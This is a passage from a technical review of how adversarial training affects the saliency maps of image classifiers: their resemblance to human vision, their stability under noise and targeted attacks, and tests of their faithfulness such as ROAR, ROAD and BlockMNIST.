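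Image generation is a more direct test of the density. The samples that Santurkar and colleagues drew from a robust classifier showed recognizable objects but scored much worse than BigGAN's on the Fréchet Inception Distance. Mirza and colleagues found that robust classifiers have to trade image quality against variety, and improved both with better starting images and a rule for when to stop. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Your Classifier Can Do More* that adversarial training "lacks generative ability." That is too strong, given the recognizable samples, but a robust classifier is clearly a much worse model of images than a model trained to generate them.

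*Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the adversarial classification loss and adds a second loss that teaches the network to tell real images from artificial ones. PGD makes the artificial images by starting from unrelated pictures and lowering their energy. On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, the resulting classifier generated better images than several strong diffusion models. The improvement from the second loss suggests that adversarial training alone does not produce a good density.

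Even this classifier doesn't learn a full density. Yin and colleagues show that at the optimum, the energy is constant over all real images, so it separates real from unreal images but doesn't measure which real images are more common. The class scores at the optimum equal $\log p(y\mid x)$, the log probabilities of the Bayes optimal classifier. Where these assumptions hold, the energy-based account gives the same gradients as the theorem about ideal classifiers.

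### Does the attack encode human vision?

Tsipras and colleagues gave the earliest of these explanations. People still see the same thing in a photograph when its pixels change slightly. Adversarial training makes a network ignore the same changes, so the network should come to process images more as people do. In their words, the set of perturbations "encodes some prior for human perception," where a prior is knowledge built in before training. They suggested that a better choice of perturbations might give gradients that match human perception even more closely.

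The argument explains why a robust network stops reacting to some things that people ignore, but not why it would use the features that people use. There are many ways to classify photographs without reacting to small changes, and some could look strange to us. The argument is incomplete without evidence that robust networks rely on more human-like features.

Reliance on shape is a good candidate explanation. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly saw the cat, while standard networks mostly answered "elephant." Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether adversarial training changes this preference for texture. They trained eleven ResNet18 networks on each of three datasets, including Caltech-256, which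 contains photographs in 257 categories. One of the eleven was a standard network that they undertrained to make its accuracy as low as that of the robust ones.

They tested the networks on photographs changed in three ways. Style transfer repaints a photograph in the style of a random painting, which destroys texture but keeps the overall shape. Strong saturation pushes every pixel toward black or white, with a similar effect. Shuffling cuts the photograph into a 4 × 4 grid and rearranges the pieces, which destroys the shape but keeps much of the texture. The last three columns give the accuracy on photographs that the network classified correctly before the change.

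| Training (Caltech-256) | Clean | Repainted | Saturated | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.32% | 16.83% | 20.03% | 51.50% |
| Standard, undertrained | 69.04% | 9.75% | 23.08% | 33.41% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 1/255 | 79.11% | 22.07% | 34.80% | 35.03% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 66.41% | 19.75% | 51.91% | 20.14% |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 8 | 69.75% | 21.62% | 49.30% | 22.19% |

The saturation results are the clearest. The ℓ2-trained network is about as accurate on clean photographs as the undertrained one, but it keeps more than twice as much of that accuracy after saturation. The gain is smaller on the repainted photographs, and the robust networks still misclassify about four in five of them. Shuffling hurts the robust networks more, as we would expect if they rely on shape. However, the undertrained network also loses a lot, so lower overall accuracy may account for part of the drop.

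A simpler explanation than human-like vision is that the attacker can overwrite fine, low-contrast texture within the budget but can't erase a strong outline. When Zhang and Zhu removed the fine detail from photographs and left only gradual changes in brightness, an adversarially trained network kept 71.1% of its accuracy and a standard one kept 15.8%. With only the fine detail left, the adversarially trained network kept 3.6% and the standard one 16.5%. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that the hidden units of robust networks detect simple, low-level features and are not strongly tuned to shape or texture. A preference for shape also doesn't require an attacker. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that training on images with distorted colors, noise and blur substantially reduces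 the preference for texture.

Zhang and Zhu also trained a network against an attacker who slightly bends the image instead of changing its pixel values. People ignore these small distortions too, so by the argument about human vision, the saliency maps should have improved. They remained quite different from the PGD-trained network's maps, and by the researchers' distance measure, they were about as far from those maps as a standard network's were. The experiment was brief and has few published details, but it suggests that making a network ignore something people ignore isn't enough to improve its saliency maps.

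### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations imply different effects of stronger training. Resemblance should keep increasing with robustness if distance to the boundary causes it, at least while the network stays close to linear. If the loss of off-manifold sensitivity causes it, resemblance should peak and then decline once training also starts to remove useful on-manifold sensitivity. Srinivas and colleagues found such a peak. Etmann and colleagues didn't see one on ImageNet, but they used a different measure and may not have trained strongly enough to reach it.

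The two explanations also make different predictions for data in which the predictive features aren't the ones people would use. A prior about human vision should favor features that make sense to people, whereas a network that follows its data should highlight whatever predicts the label. The classifier from Santurkar and colleagues followed its data, associating horses with blue sky.

The distinction between signal and distractor depends on the label, so it can't explain readable gradients in a network trained without labels. Yet *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) reports that a robust network trained without labels on CIFAR-10 has less noisy saliency maps that follow the image. The evidence is a set of pictures, but it suggests that resistance to off-manifold changes can produce much of the effect on its own. The signal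 may do more to explain why the gradient favors the object over its background.

The energy-based account better explains what happens when the starting image isn't realistic. Off-manifold robustness concerns the gradient at a real image, so it doesn't explain why following gradients from a blurry random start should lead to a recognizable dog. An energy that is lower for realistic images would explain this, and robust classifiers can produce recognizable objects from such starts. A rough version of the energy account is therefore plausible, even though the density is too poor to compete with a real generator's.

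Tsipras and colleagues also wondered whether robust classifiers resemble generative adversarial networks, in which a generator and a classifier train against each other, because both involve training against an opponent. But Srinivas and colleagues found the same pattern with a gradient penalty, which involves no opponent, as with PGD, so the opponent can't be essential.

Off-manifold robustness is the explanation that best fits these results. It covers ℓ2 training, applies to several training methods and correctly predicts that too much robustness makes the gradients worse. Its main weakness is that no one has proved that training a deep network for robustness removes off-manifold sensitivity first. A direct test would use artificial images with a known manifold, so researchers could measure the on-manifold and off-manifold parts of the gradient exactly instead of estimating them with an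 autoencoder.

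## Are the saliency maps more stable?

Adversarial training makes saliency maps more stable under random noise and, in most tests, harder to manipulate deliberately. The gain varies a lot between networks. One published score suggests that the maps become less stable, but it can worsen even when the map changes less.

Stability matters because people act on these maps. A doctor might use one to decide where to take a biopsy. If a second scan looks identical and gets the same diagnosis, but its map highlights a different spot, the doctor has little reason to trust either map. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that an attacker can create such pairs. Their attack works like PGD, but it tries to change the saliency map instead of raising the loss, and it keeps only images whose prediction is unchanged. One version lowers the importance of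 the top-ranked pixels, another moves the map's center of mass as far as possible, and a third raises the importance of a region the attacker chooses. For a photograph of a truck, the third version moved the highlighted area to a cloud above it.

"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested 512 ImageNet photographs on a standard network. After random changes of 8 brightness steps per pixel, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed the same, and deliberate attacks lowered that overlap further. This is a strict measure, since 1,000 pixels are about 2% of such an image. Random noise mostly reshuffled the top pixels without changing the map's overall shape, but the attacks could change the shape too. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the tested methods to attack, but it was still vulnerable.

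Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the instability comes from the network, not from the saliency method. The gradient correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both images, but that sensitivity changes quickly between them. Training the network differently might therefore make the maps more stable.

### Why the map can change when the prediction doesn't

For a small perturbation $\delta$, the change in the gradient of a score $f$ is approximately

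$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx \nabla^2 f(x)\,\delta$$

where $\nabla^2 f$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The map's stability therefore depends on the curvature of the score. A linear model has no curvature, so its map never changes.

Bhusal and colleagues derive a bound for the next simplest case, a one-layer model $f(x) = h(w^\top x)$ with a smooth activation function $h$. Its gradient is $h'(w^\top x)\,w$. When the image changes by $\delta$, only the factor $h'$ changes. By the mean-value theorem, it changes by $h''(\xi)\,w^\top\delta$ for some $\xi$ between the old and new values of $w^\top x$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits $|w^\top\delta|$ to $\|w\|_2\|\delta\|_2$, which gives

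$$\|\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \sup_z|h''(z)|\;\|w\|_2^2\;\|\delta\|_2$$

The bound grows with the curvature of the activation and with the square of the weight norm. For Integrated Gradients with baseline $x'$, the corresponding bound is

$$\left(\sup_z|h'(z)|\,\|w\|_2 + \tfrac12\sup_z|h''(z)|\,\|w\|_2^2\,\|x-x'\|_2\right)\|\delta\|_2$$

The first term is there because Integrated Gradients multiplies by $x - x'$, so its scores change with the image even when the gradient is constant.

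Adversarial training shrinks the weights of linear models, so the bound suggests more stable maps. But the bound covers only changes in the map's overall scale, because a one-layer model's map has the same pattern for every image. In the two-pixel example with weights (2, −1), let the output be the probability of the positive class. Moving the image from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.40, 0.60) changes the gradient from (0.470, −0.235) to (0.495, −0.248). The difference has length 0.028, within the bound of 0.068. Both gradients are multiples of (2, −1), so the two maps are identical once the software rescales their brightness. The bound also requires a finite $h''$, which ReLU lacks at its kink.

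The pattern in a saliency map can change once a network has two competing paths. Take the score $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, which a small ReLU network can compute. At the image (0.51, 0.49), the score is 0.51 and the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.49, 0.51), the score is still 0.51, but the gradient is (0, 1). Each pixel changed by only 0.02, about five brightness steps, yet all the importance moved from one pixel to the other.

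Adversarial training doesn't directly prevent this, because its loss depends on the scores within the box and not on how their gradients vary. A ripple of height 0.001 in the score barely affects the worst-case loss, but if the ripple is narrow enough, its slope can swing between −1 and 1. PGD training may still smooth the gradient as a side effect, but this has to be tested.

In the one-layer model, the input direction that most changes the prediction is also the one that most changes the map, so an attack on the map is also an attack on the prediction. In a deeper network, Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found them nearly perpendicular. A network that resists attacks on its predictions can therefore still be vulnerable to attacks on its maps.

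### Stability under random noise

Bhusal and colleagues measured stability for the three kinds of network from their user study: standard, adversarially trained, and adversarially trained with smoothing. They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet18 on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. For each dataset, they computed maps for 1,000 random test images that all three networks classified correctly.

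To measure how stable the maps are when the input changes, they added random noise to each image without changing the prediction, then compared the maps for the original and noisy images using the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images patch by patch, and equals 1 if the images are identical. On all three datasets, the standard network's maps changed most as the noise grew. Adversarial training made the original and noisy maps more similar, and smoothing increased the similarity further, most clearly on ImageNette.

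Part of this gain may come from sparsity, because two mostly black maps match over most of their area even if their bright pixels are in different places. Gong and colleagues saw this with another method, whose sparse maps had a high SSIM even though their most salient regions differed. But on ImageNette, adversarial training hardly changed the Gini index, a measure of sparsity, so sparsity can't explain much of the improvement there.

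The results differed for output-side stability. The table shows it as Relative Output Stability (ROS), where lower is better, next to the Gini index.

| Dataset and method | Gini, standard | Gini, adversarial | Gini, smoothed | ROS, standard | ROS, adversarial | ROS, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, plain gradient | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
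| ImageNette, plain gradient | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette, Integrated Gradients | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

Adversarial training raised the Gini index in every row, by up to 0.20, but it also raised ROS in every row. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that it makes saliency maps sparser but reduces their output-side stability.

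### What the output-side score measures

For a map $\phi(x)$ and class scores $z(x)$, the definition is

$$\mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{\delta}\ \frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x+\delta)}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\|z(x)-z(x+\delta)\|,\ c\right)}$$

The division in the numerator is entry by entry, $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the maximum is taken over small perturbations that leave the predicted class unchanged. The idea is reasonable because if a network responds to two similar images in almost the same way, their explanations should also be almost the same.

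This ratio is misleading because adversarial training aims to reduce its denominator, the change in class scores. Suppose a perturbation changes a standard network's map by 40% and its class scores by 2, giving a ratio of 0.2. If adversarial training halves the change in the map to 20% but cuts the change in the scores to 0.5, the ratio doubles to 0.4, even though the map has become twice as stable. Taking the maximum adds to the problem, because the largest ratio often comes from a perturbation that hardly changes the scores.

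Sparsity can also raise the numerator. A pixel that goes from 0.001 to 0.003 has a relative change of 2, while one that goes from 1 to 1.5 has a relative change of only 0.5. Most people looking at the map would notice only the second change. Sparse maps have many tiny values, so they can score badly because of pixels that look black both before and after.

The higher ROS is therefore compatible with the better SSIM and doesn't show that the maps change more. Bhusal and colleagues report only the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the scores, so their results don't show which of the two is responsible for the higher ROS.

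Their training settings also limit how far the results generalize. The CIFAR-10 network, trained with the large budget of 0.1, had a reported accuracy of 54.3% under attack. That would be surprisingly high if the test attack used the same budget, since Madry and colleagues' network did worse against a budget less than a third as large, so the test attack was probably weaker. On ImageNette, the budget was only 1/255 and the step size was 2/255, so a single step could cross the whole range of changes allowed to a pixel. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images from 96.3% to 70.8% but raised accuracy under attack only from 1.6% to 12.2%. With ten classes, a network that gave the same answer for every image would reach about 10%, so the ImageNette results provide little evidence about robust networks.

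### Smoothing the network's activations

The smoothing block of Bhusal and colleagues acts on the grids of activations inside the network, known as feature maps. It blurs each grid with a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred grids using learned weights, and adds the result to the original grids:

$$A \;\rightarrow\; A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\left(\mathcal{G}_\sigma(A)\right)$$

$A$ stands for the feature maps, $\mathcal{G}_\sigma$ for the blur and $\mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}$ for the mixing. The block is meant to reduce rapid variation in the activations, which would otherwise carry over into the input gradient. The original feature maps still pass through unblurred, so the block can reduce the relative weight of this variation but can't remove it.

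Smoothing lowered the Gini index by at most 0.01. The share of the rise in ROS that it reversed varied widely. For the plain gradient, it reversed about two thirds of the rise on Fashion-MNIST and more than three quarters on ImageNette, but on CIFAR-10 ROS fell only from 2.55 to 2.54. The position of the smoothing block mattered little. On CIFAR-10, ROS exceeded the standard network's by 0.21 with the block in its usual place after the first stage, by 0.23 after the second and by 0.24 after the third. Without smoothing the excess was 0.22, so the later positions gave no benefit.

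Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Bhusal and colleagues give a formula that sets the width of the Gaussian from the size of the image, and for ImageNette's 224-pixel images the width is about 34 pixels. At that width, the nine weights of a 3 × 3 filter differ by less than 0.1%, so the blur is practically a plain average. They also trained a network with a plain average filter, which should behave almost identically, but its ROS was 2.52, compared with 2.77 for the Gaussian version. This gap is larger than the 0.14 increase they attribute to adversarial training on the same dataset. They also report the smoothed CIFAR-10 figure for Integrated Gradients inconsistently, as 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another. The first is above the standard network's 4.25 and the second is below it.

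The rise for the plain gradient on Fashion-MNIST, from 11.03 to 13.12, is large enough to take more seriously. But the best filter on that dataset depended on the attribution method. A median filter lowered ROS to 10.01 for plain gradients and raised it to 11.94 for Integrated Gradients. The study also didn't include a network with standard training and the smoothing block, so it can't show whether the block's benefit depends on adversarial training.

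### Attacks aimed at the map

Random noise is a mild test of a saliency map's stability, because an attacker who targets the map can search for the perturbation that changes it most. Published results on such attacks seem to conflict.

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, found that adversarial training made saliency maps almost no more stable. They compared small convolutional networks trained on MNIST with and without adversarial training, and attacked the saliency maps with an ℓ2 version of the attack by Ghorbani and colleagues. After the attack, the most salient quarter of the pixels overlapped with the original quarter by 57.3% for the standard network and 58.5% for the adversarially trained one. Two random quarters would overlap by 25% on average. The adversarially trained network's maps looked clean, so a map can be easy to read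 without being stable.

This was a demanding test, with an attack budget of ten times the standard deviation of the pixel values, or about 3.1 when brightness runs from 0 to 1. That is roughly twice the ℓ2 budget Tsipras and colleagues used for training on MNIST. The attacker also had to keep the prediction unchanged, which probably ruled out more perturbations for the standard network than for the robust one.

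Gong and colleagues used the same kind of attack on 500 ImageNette images and got a much more favorable result. They trained EfficientNets, a modern convolutional design, mostly with one-step attacks. The standard network's maps changed under weak attacks, even with SmoothGrad averaging. The adversarially trained networks' maps changed much less, as measured by both SSIM and the overlap of the most salient 40% of pixels. Versions of the training that penalize the gradient patch by patch, or combine an ℓ1 and a squared ℓ2 penalty, produced slightly more stable maps than the ordinary ℓ∞ version.

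Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, argue that robust classification and robust explanations aren't closely linked. Their attacker tries to make one image's saliency map match another's, and they measure the squared distance between the two maps before and after the attack. They first trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with an adjustable strength. At the highest strength, the distance after the attack was 11.6 (in units of 10⁻⁷), compared with 6.2 without adversarial training, but the distance before the attack was also higher, at 18.6 compared with 10.4. This is probably because the robust network's maps are sparser, and two maps that concentrate on different pixels differ more than two diffuse ones. The attack reduced the distance by 4.2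 units for the standard network and 7.1 for the robust network, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the robust network wasn't better protected.

An absolute decrease isn't a fair comparison when the starting points differ so much. Dividing the final distance by the initial one gives the share of the difference that survives the attack. In the TRADES experiment, this share was 60% for the standard network and 62% for the most robust one, which is practically no change. The same calculation for networks trained by the method of Madry and colleagues gives a more positive picture:

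| Share of the initial distance left | Small network, standard | Small network, adversarial | ResNet18, standard | ResNet18, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78% | 80% | 55% | 85% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 68% | 71% | 54% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 41% | 44% | 68% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61% | 66% | 39% | 68% |
| TinyImageNet | 66% | 71% | 47% | 75% |

These maps multiply each gradient value by the pixel's value. Adversarial training helped in nine of the ten comparisons, all except the small network on CIFAR-10. The gains were at most 6 percentage points for the small network and 17 to 30 points for ResNet18. With plain gradients, the share for the small network on CIFAR-10 rose from 58% to 63%, so the exception may be specific to these maps or an error.

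This pattern also helps reconcile the earlier studies. Levine and colleagues found a gain of about one point for a small network on MNIST, and there is a similarly small gain in Chen and colleagues' data for that setting. Gong and colleagues saw a large improvement, but with a larger network trained on photographs. Small networks may gain less, though the studies differ in too many ways to be sure. The figures also need some caution because the small adversarially trained network's reported accuracy on Fashion-MNIST is 62.85% on clean images and 73.98% under attack, and accuracy under attack can't be the higher of the two.

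### Training for stable maps directly

If stable maps are the goal, training can include them in the objective. Levine and colleagues minimized

$$L(x, y) + \lambda\,\|g(x) - g(\tilde x)\|_2^2$$

where $g$ is the saliency map, $\tilde x$ is the image after an attack on that map, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is adversarial training with a different target. The attacker looks for the image whose map differs most from the original, and the network learns to keep the two maps alike. On MNIST, the overlap after the attack rose from 57.3% to more than 80%, with only a slight loss of accuracy even for large $\lambda$. The maps of unaltered images became cleaner too. That is far more than the 1.2 points gained from adversarial training for classification, although the evidence comes from one small network and simple images.

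Chen and colleagues added a similar penalty to adversarial training, but used random noise instead of an attack on the map. They also tried a negative penalty, which rewards the network for maps that change under noise. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack stayed between 29.1% and 29.7% in all versions. The final distance after an attack on the map was 21.9 with ordinary adversarial training, 8.0 with the penalty and 36.3 with the negative penalty.

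They read this as evidence that stable maps and robust predictions can vary independently, and that flattening the map's response to noise makes it easier to manipulate. The first conclusion is plausible, but the second depends on their measuring distance in absolute terms. The penalty had already made the maps of different images more alike before any attack, lowering the initial distance from 32.0 to 12.0. The share of that distance that remained after the attack was 67% with the penalty, 68% without it and 52% with the reward. The order differs on other datasets, so the experiment doesn't settle whether a penalty based on random noise protects the map.

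Another approach leaves the network unchanged and guarantees a minimum of stability. Levine and colleagues modified SmoothGrad by marking the most salient pixels in each noisy copy of an image. A pixel's final value $\bar h$ is the share of copies in which it is marked. Let $\bar h_{[i]}$ be the $i$-th largest value, $\sigma$ the noise level and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. If

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_{[i]}) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge \bar h_{[2K-i]}$$

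then at least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels stay in the top $K$ under any perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.03$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, for example, a value of 0.80 at rank $i$ is enough if the value at rank $2K-i$ is no higher than 0.71. The guarantee is expensive, as it takes about 8,000 noisy copies per image to estimate the values accurately enough. It also covers only tiny perturbations, far below the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

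### From the image to the decision boundary

In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) compared maps over a longer distance, from an image to the nearest decision boundary. The "normal" in the title is the normal vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary. For a linear classifier, the gradient points along this vector everywhere. A ReLU network divides the space of images into many regions and is linear within each, so its boundary consists of flat pieces. If the nearest piece doesn't touch the image's region, the gradient at the image is perpendicular to the boundary the network would have if that region's linear function applied everywhere, which may not match the real one.

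Their main proposition links this to stability. Suppose that near an image $x$, the map changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance. If $x_b$ is the nearest point on the boundary and $n$ is the normal vector there, then

$$\|n - g(x)\|_2 \le \lambda\,\|x - x_b\|_2$$

This follows almost directly from the definitions, because $n$ here is the gradient at $x_b$. A stable map is therefore close to the boundary's normal vector. But the proposition doesn't guarantee that robust networks have such maps, because their boundaries are farther away, which loosens the bound unless $\lambda$ falls by even more.

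Wang and colleagues measured the distance between the two gradients for published ResNet50 networks, using several attacks to find a nearby boundary point. On CIFAR-10, the average distance was about 60 for the standard network and 1.2 for one adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. On ImageNet, it was 8.5 for the standard network, 0.4 after ℓ2 training with a budget of 3, and 1.6 after ℓ∞ training with a budget of 8/255.

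The drop is large, but the distances are not scaled by the length of the gradients. Adversarial training makes gradients much shorter, so the distance between them would fall even if the angle stayed the same. The angle would be a better test of whether the pattern is stable. The results fit the idea that robust networks have steadier gradients all the way to the boundary, but they don't establish how much steadier.

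### Stability when the network is trained again

Two networks with the same design and similar accuracy can give different maps for the same image only because they started training from different random weights. A user who wants to learn about the task rather than one particular network would want the maps to agree. Gong and colleagues trained pairs of networks on ImageNette with different starting weights, and replaced about a tenth of the training images with others. They then compared each pair's maps on 500 images that neither network was trained on.

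Adversarial training made the maps in a pair considerably more alike, and helped more than SmoothGrad and other methods that clean up a map afterwards. The version with combined ℓ1 and squared ℓ2 penalties did best. Gong and colleagues suggest that the squared term makes training less sensitive to changes in the data. Adversarial training can make maps more consistent between networks as well as between similar images, but the evidence for this comes from one dataset and mostly from one-step training.

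## Do the maps show what the model uses?

A saliency map can be clear, sparse and stable and still be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which a map marks the features that the model's prediction depends on. Maps of adversarially trained networks score better than maps of standard ones on most tests of faithfulness. The best evidence comes from artificial images in which researchers know which part matters. Tests on photographs mostly give the same result, but they have serious flaws. Adversarial training produces a different classifier, so even a perfectly faithful map of that classifier doesn't explain the standard one.

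Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) warn against judging maps by their looks in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*. Their example is Guided Backpropagation, a method that alters the gradient as it passes back through the network and produces very sharp maps. Other researchers had proved that these maps partly reconstruct the input image and have little to do with the network's decision.

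In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a sanity check that can catch such methods. It replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and draws the map again. A map that hardly changes can't have depended on what the network had learned. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) reports that plain gradients pass such checks on images, while Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input fail. But in *Generating Deep Networks Explanations with Robust Attribution Alignment*, Zeng, Kowsar and colleagues (2021) found that plain gradient maps looked much the same after they randomized the last block of a ResNet18. They judged by eye and left the earlier layers intact, which may explain the difference. A method can pass the check and still mark the wrong pixels, because the check tests only whether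 its maps change with the weights.

### Removing pixels

A deletion test removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and records how quickly the network's accuracy or confidence falls. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first. If the map is faithful, the output should change quickly in both tests. But a photograph with gray patches is unlike anything in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. This is a particular problem when comparing two networks, since one may simply be less affected by unusual images.

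Sara Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain," to avoid this problem:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in each image with a constant value.
3. Train a new network of the same design on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy counts as a better map.

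The new network is trained on images with pixels removed, so these images are no longer outside its training distribution. This requires retraining for each combination of attribution method and share of pixels removed.

A deeper weakness is that ROAR measures the accuracy of a new network rather than the one the map is supposed to explain. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and either one is enough to predict the label. If the original network uses only the first, a perfect map marks that pixel. ROAR removes it, the new network learns to use the second, and accuracy stays the same, so the perfect map gets the worst possible score.

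ROAR can also give a good score to a map that contains no information about the network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example in which the label equals the first of two random pixels. A map that always ranks the first pixel highest gets the best possible score, although it would be the same for every network. Song and colleagues also found that ROAR depends heavily on the shape of the removed area. On photographs of birds, accuracy was 71.0% after removing a random half of the pixels but 28.2% after removing a single random rectangle of the same area, although neither choice of pixels involved a network. Blurring a map improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring can't add information about the network.

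The holes can also reveal the class. If a map marks exactly the pixels of an airplane, blacking them out leaves an airplane-shaped hole. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that the new network can then learn to classify the holes, so its accuracy no longer measures how much information the removal destroyed. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that ordinary deletion and insertion tests also leak information through the pattern of removed pixels.

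Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, developed ROAD, "remove and debias," to reduce this leak. ROAD replaces each removed pixel with a noisy blend of its neighbors, which makes the removed pixels hard to detect. It also skips the retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation. But blurring the maps improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons, even more often than it improved ROAR scores.

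This bias matters for adversarial training because the large gradient values of an adversarially trained network tend to cluster on the object, while those of a standard network are scattered. The clustered maps may therefore score better on removal tests whether or not they are more faithful.

### Images with a known answer

Shah and colleagues avoided these problems by building a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the useful information was. Each image consists of two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square crossed by lines, which is the same in every image and so carries no information about the class. The digit is on top in a random half of the images.

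They trained a ResNet18 and a simple fully connected network on these images, each with standard training and with PGD under an ℓ2 budget. Every network classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Blacking out the uninformative block changed almost none of the predictions, which confirmed that the networks were using the digit. A faithful map should therefore mark the digit and leave the other block blank. The gradients of the standard networks marked both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks marked only the digit.

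One possible explanation is that standard networks respond to any lines and edges, including those in the uninformative block. Shah and colleagues tested another, which they call feature leakage. On this explanation, the gradient for an image marks where the digit is in that image and also where digits appear in other images. They built a second dataset, BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always on top. The uninformative block still has its lines, but no image has a digit there. On this dataset, the standard networks' gradients marked only the digit, as feature leakage predicts.

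This is the clearest evidence that adversarial training can make gradients more faithful, because it doesn't depend on removing pixels or on anyone's opinion of what looks right. However, the images are very simple, and natural photographs have no background guaranteed to be uninformative.

### How features leak into the gradient

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage occurs in a simplified version of the dataset. An input consists of $d$ blocks, and the label $y$ is +1 or −1:

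$$x = [\,\eta g_1,\ \dots,\ y u^* + \eta g_j,\ \dots,\ \eta g_d\,]$$

The vector $u^*$ is the signal, the $g_i$ are random noise, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the noise. The signal's position $j$ is random, but always in the first half of the blocks. The theorem concerns a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer and a classifier with the largest possible margin, which ordinary training reaches if it converges. If $\eta < 1/(10d)$, there is such a classifier whose loss gradient has the same length in every block of the first half and is zero in the second half. The gradient therefore shows which blocks could contain the signal, but not which one does. The theorem guarantees only that such a classifier exists, so training might in principle find another one with the same margin.

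In an experiment without noise, each input had ten numbers. One of the first five was +1 or −1, and the rest were zero. A standard network with 10,000 hidden units and a network of the same design trained against ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.35 were both 100% accurate. The standard network gave equal weight to all five positions, as the theorem suggests, while the adversarially trained one clearly marked the position that held the signal.

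Two hand-built classifiers show how this difference can arise. The simplest solution adds the first five numbers and takes the sign of the sum. The gradient of that sum is 1 at all five positions for every input. With the label +1, the sum is 1, but an attacker with a budget of 0.35 can lower each of the five numbers and bring the sum to 1 − 1.75 = −0.75, which gives the wrong answer. A more robust classifier first moves every number 0.35 closer to zero and sets any number within 0.35 of zero to zero, which a few ReLU units can do. Under attack, the signal falls from 1 to 0.65 and contributes 0.30, while the four other numbers fall to −0.35 and contribute nothing, so the answer stays right. The threshold also removes the leakage, so on the clean input the gradient is 1 at the signal and 0 everywhere else.

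The gradient of the summing classifier correctly shows that raising any of the five numbers would raise the score. It is misleading only when someone reads it as showing which part of this input produced the score, since four of the five numbers are zero and contribute nothing. Users of saliency maps usually want to know what produced the score, and in this example adversarial training makes the gradient a good guide to that as well.

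Shah and colleagues do not establish how adversarial training suppresses leakage in deep networks. The threshold is a plausible mechanism, because the MNIST network that Madry and colleagues inspected had also learned thresholds in its first layer.

### Retraining tests on real images

For real images, Shah and colleagues modified ROAR so that it compares the top and bottom of a map's ranking directly. They keep only the share $k$ of pixel values with the largest gradients, set the rest to zero, and train a new network. They do the same with the smallest gradients and subtract:

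$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{top } k \text{ kept}) - \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k \text{ kept})$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with large gradients are less useful for classification than those with small ones.

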